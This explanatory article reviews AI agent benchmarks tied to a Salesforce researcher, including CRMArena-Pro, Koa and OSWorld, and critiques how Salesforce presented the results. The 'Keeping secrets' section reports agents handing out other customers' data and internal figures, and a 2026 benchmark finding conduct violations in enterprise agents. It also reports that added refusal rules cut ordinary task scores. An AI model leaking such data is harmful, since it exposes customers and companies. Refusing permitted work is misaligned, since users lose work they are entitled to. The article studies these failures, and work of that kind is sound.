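Wang and colleagues say the quality of training data matters more than the amount, and that they used OpenAI's models to remove bad examples. In their own evaluation, the largest xLAM ranked first on a public function-calling leaderboard. They also disclose that an earlier version fell from second on the leaderboard's first edition to 16th on the next. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesforce has admitted that it built the first xLAM assuming a customer's query would contain all the information needed. Customers often leave some of it out, and the group's next large test showed how much that matters.

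### Two simulated companies

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025) tested nine general-purpose models on office work inside Salesforce's software. Xiong is the eighth of its nine authors and also co-wrote its predecessor, *CRMArena*, which covered only customer service.

The group invented two companies, one selling to businesses (B2B) and one to consumers (B2C). GPT-4o generated 29,101 records for the first and 54,569 for the second, and the group loaded them into working Salesforce accounts. For each company, ten professionals who used Salesforce several times a day tried sample tasks. About two-thirds rated the B2B data realistic or very realistic, and slightly fewer said the same of the B2C data.

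The benchmark has 19 kinds of task, with 100 queries of each kind for each company. They fall under four skills:

- Workflow execution (two kinds) means following a procedure. One task is to assign a support case to the employee who has closed the most cases about the same issue, with rules for breaking ties.
- Policy compliance (four kinds) includes deciding whether a price quote breaks a company rule, and which help article contains the rule.
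- Textual reasoning (five kinds) covers answering questions from help articles and finding information in sales calls and emails.
- Database work (eight kinds) requires looking up records and calculating with them, for example to find which employee handles cases fastest.

At each step the agent writes out its reasoning, then either searches the company's records or replies to the user. When the answer is definite, such as an employee's ID, the agent has to match it exactly. For free-text answers, the score measures how many words overlap with a reference answer, so the reported "success rate" includes some partial credit.

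Huang and colleagues ran the tasks in two settings. In a single exchange, the request contains everything the agent needs. In a longer conversation, another language model plays a user who gives out the details gradually. A user who wants to know which employee had the shortest handling time might ask only who "performed best", so the agent has to ask what that means. (The simulated user's instructions contain a slip. In one sample exchange, a user who wants the shortest handling time asks for the longest. The group found only one faulty user in 20 conversations that it checked, so the slip probably did little harm.)

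| Model | B2B, single exchange | B2B, conversation | B2C, single exchange | B2C, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |
| o1 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 | 30.1 | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6 | 23.7 | 37.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |

The paper's headline success rates are about 58% in single exchanges and 35% in conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved both, the best scores in their settings, but the 58% comes from the consumer (B2C) company and the 35% from the B2B one. Within the same company, Gemini scored lower in conversations than in single exchanges, by 19 points for B2B and 28 points for B2C.

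The overall score also gives the four skills equal weight, although workflow covers only two of the 19 kinds of task. This raises the best models' scores, because workflow was their strongest skill by far. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83% on workflow for the B2B company and 90% for the consumer one. Weighting all 19 kinds of task equally would lower its overall score from 58% to about 55%. Even on workflow, its scores fell to 54.5% and 40% in conversations, so a company that automated case routing based on the single-exchange results could get much worse results than it expected.

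Huang and colleagues examined 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine of them the agent never got all the information it needed. The better models generally asked more clarifying questions.

### Keeping secrets

The benchmark also includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as those for another customer's phone number, internal performance figures or unpublished rules for judging sales leads. With the ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of them. In a real deployment, access controls like those in Salesforce's Trust Layer could keep some of this data from the agent, but the agent needs much of it to do its job.

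The group then added explicit rules telling the agent to decline such requests. In single exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24.2% of them, up from 0.4%, but its average score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. In conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on those tasks fell from 26.1% to 15.1%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, reaching 62.9% refusals in single exchanges with no drop in its task score, although that score was only 8.5% to begin with. Even so, a company that relied on written rules alone would have lost some useful work and still leaked most of what it wanted to protect.

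The wider problem of conduct persists in newer models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports violations in 40% of 2,304 runs overall, and in 22% to 24% of runs for the four best models. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Average success and consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds on 58% of tasks, and a company gives it one randomly chosen task five times. If each attempt has an independent 58% chance of success, whatever the task, the chance that all five succeed is 0.58⁵, or about 6.6%. If the agent instead always succeeds on 58% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, that chance is 58%. Both agents would have the same expected score on CRMArena-Pro.

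The chance of five successes is the average of p⁵ across the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. Real agents should fall between the two extremes. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 26% of the time on the other half also averages 58%, and its chance of five successes is about 30%.

The agent that always succeeds or always fails on a given task is much easier to use, because the company can learn which tasks it handles and give the rest to people. This only helps if the company knows the tasks in advance. On five different tasks picked at random, any of these agents has about a 6.6% chance of completing all five.

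Huang and colleagues report no measure of repeated success, so their scores don't show which sort of agent they tested. Later benchmarks do measure it. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried each general task three times. It succeeded every time on 75.2% of the tasks and only once or twice on about 16%, so it succeeded at least once on 91.3%. *MultiVerse* (2026), a November test of twelve models, reports an average success rate of 49.2%, and 32.9% for success in all three runs. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be about 12%. Success evidently depends a lot on the task, and also on the model, since the figures combine strong and weak ones. This is better for businesses than the 6.6% calculation suggests, but the average success rate still falls by about a third when the agent has to succeed three times.

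### "Jagged intelligence" and the case for Agentforce

In 2025 Salesforce promoted its work on reliability with the phrase "jagged intelligence", meaning that a model can do hard things and still fail at easy ones. *In AI we trust?* (Savarese, 2025), a sponsored article on the technology news site GeekWire, gives the example of a model that can beat a chess grandmaster but can't finish a child's puzzle. VentureBeat reported that the company had released SIMPLE, a set of 225 easy reasoning questions, to measure the problem. VentureBeat quoted Savarese and Shelby Heinecke, a research manager, but not Xiong. Salesforce's own article on the subject is unsigned.

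A model can be jagged without being inconsistent, though Salesforce treats the two as much the same thing. A model that always wins at chess and always fails the puzzle is very jagged but perfectly consistent. A set of easy questions can reveal jaggedness, but finding inconsistency requires repeated attempts at the same question. Savarese does acknowledge in the GeekWire article that an agent's behaviour can vary from run to run, and recommends repeated testing and training to make it more stable.

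Savarese then writes that, in the CRMArena-Pro results, "generic LLM agents" complete only 58% of simple tasks and barely more than a third of complex ones. In the next paragraph, he says that the AI in Agentforce "is built differently", supported by company data, the Trust Layer and a testing centre.

The benchmark didn't test Agentforce. Huang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in a standard research set-up with two search tools. Those models struggled, but the results don't show how well Agentforce would have done. Savarese's description of the figures is also loose. The "simple" and "complex" tasks were largely the same tasks, but the simple version gave the information at once and the complex version gave it gradually. The 58% figure was the best model's score. The nine models averaged about 36% in the same setting, so citing the average would have made generic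 agents look considerably worse.

Salesforce offers a different kind of evidence for Agentforce itself. It says the product resolved 70% of 1-800Accountant's chats during tax season without an appointment, case or call. That is useful to a firm with too many calls, but a chat would also count as resolved if the customer accepted wrong tax advice and left.

A better test came in 2026 with Koa, a language model that Salesforce built for Agentforce-style work by further training an open Nvidia model. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Salesforce Koa*, report that it completed 87% of the tasks on CRMAgentBench, a set of customer-service, sales and marketing conversations. The benchmark checks both what the agent said and which records it changed, and gives no partial credit. Xiong, who had left for Recursive Superintelligence, isn't an author.

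Koa scored 87%, compared with 79% for the original model, which supports the claim that training on business tasks helps. The result gives less support to the claim that generic models are inadequate, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 91% without Salesforce's training. The test had only 97 tasks, so Koa trailed them by about four tasks, and the ranking isn't very reliable. Koa beat GPT-5.5 on an internal set of real tool requests labelled by people, choosing the right function with the right details 84.8% of the time, compared with 78.8%.

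Koa's 87% can't be compared with the 58% from 2025 because the tasks and the scoring differ. There seem to be no published CRMArena-Pro scores for Koa, Agentforce or any of the leading models of 2026. Measuring consistency requires running each task more than once. Chen and colleagues ran one public customer-service test four times per task, but they report only the average.

### Xiong's lecture on agents that use computers

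On 17 March 2025, Xiong gave a solo lecture, "Multimodal Agents: From Perception to Action", for an open online course run by Berkeley RDI, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Two sets of published notes are good evidence for the lecture's topics and figures, but not for Xiong's exact words. *Lecture 07* records that Xiong opened optimistically, describing the intelligence of the leading models as growing rapidly and even surpassing that of humans. Xiong then showed scores that were much less impressive.

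*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper with 17 authors including Xiong, introduced a test of whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer. The test has 369 tasks in common programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. Each task starts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset, often with files already open as if someone had stopped halfway through. The agent sees the screen, sometimes with a text description of its buttons and menus, and controls the mouse and keyboard. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent earns credit for reporting that they are.

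A script then checks the state of the computer. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks whether they are gone. An agent can use any method that works, but it can't pass just by saying it has finished. This makes OSWorld's scoring more trustworthy than comparing words, although a script can still miss damage that its author didn't think to check for.

The second set of notes, *Multimodal agents*, lists OSWorld scores of 75% for people, about 12% for GPT-4V in the previous year, 22% for Anthropic's computer-use system and 38% for OpenAI's Operator. The OSWorld paper confirms the 12% but gives 72.36% for people, so either the lecture used a different figure or the note-taker misheard. Operator's 38% may also be too high, since Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows OpenAI's computer-use model at about 31% in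 July 2025.

According to the notes, Xiong said in the lecture that agents performed poorly when the screen layout changed or there was visual noise. Xie and colleagues describe the same weakness, including trouble with unexpected windows. These conditions are common on office workers' screens, so an agent that passes a test on a tidy desktop could easily fail on a real one. Xiong also returned to data quality, which the xLAM post had discussed, and presented results in which models trained on a smaller, cleaner dataset outperformed those trained on larger mixed ones.

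Agents have since passed the human score. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on the verified version of OSWorld and the best complete agent system had reached 90.2%, though according to Yutori's copy, most entries are based on a single run. The research group Epoch AI says a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer, which is less than an office job requires.

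*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim that needs evidence from email, a bank account and an old report. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

Scores have risen quickly since that June paper. In November, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, on a version whose tasks and grading Anthropic had modified. The highest full-completion score on its list without such changes was 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI reports 72.6% partial credit for GPT-6 Astra on a subset of the tasks. Full completion is usually the relevant measure for a business, because someone still has to find the mistake in an expenses claim with the wrong amount.

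The failures on these long tasks resemble those in CRMArena-Pro. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that guess when they should ask the user, miss messages that arrive mid-task and lose track of what they were told earlier. An undated post on Xiong's Salesforce author page, presumably signed with colleagues, discusses this forgetting over a longer period. It opens with an assistant that forgets a project's requirements between Monday and Wednesday, or needs 30 seconds to recall a preference the user mentioned the day before.
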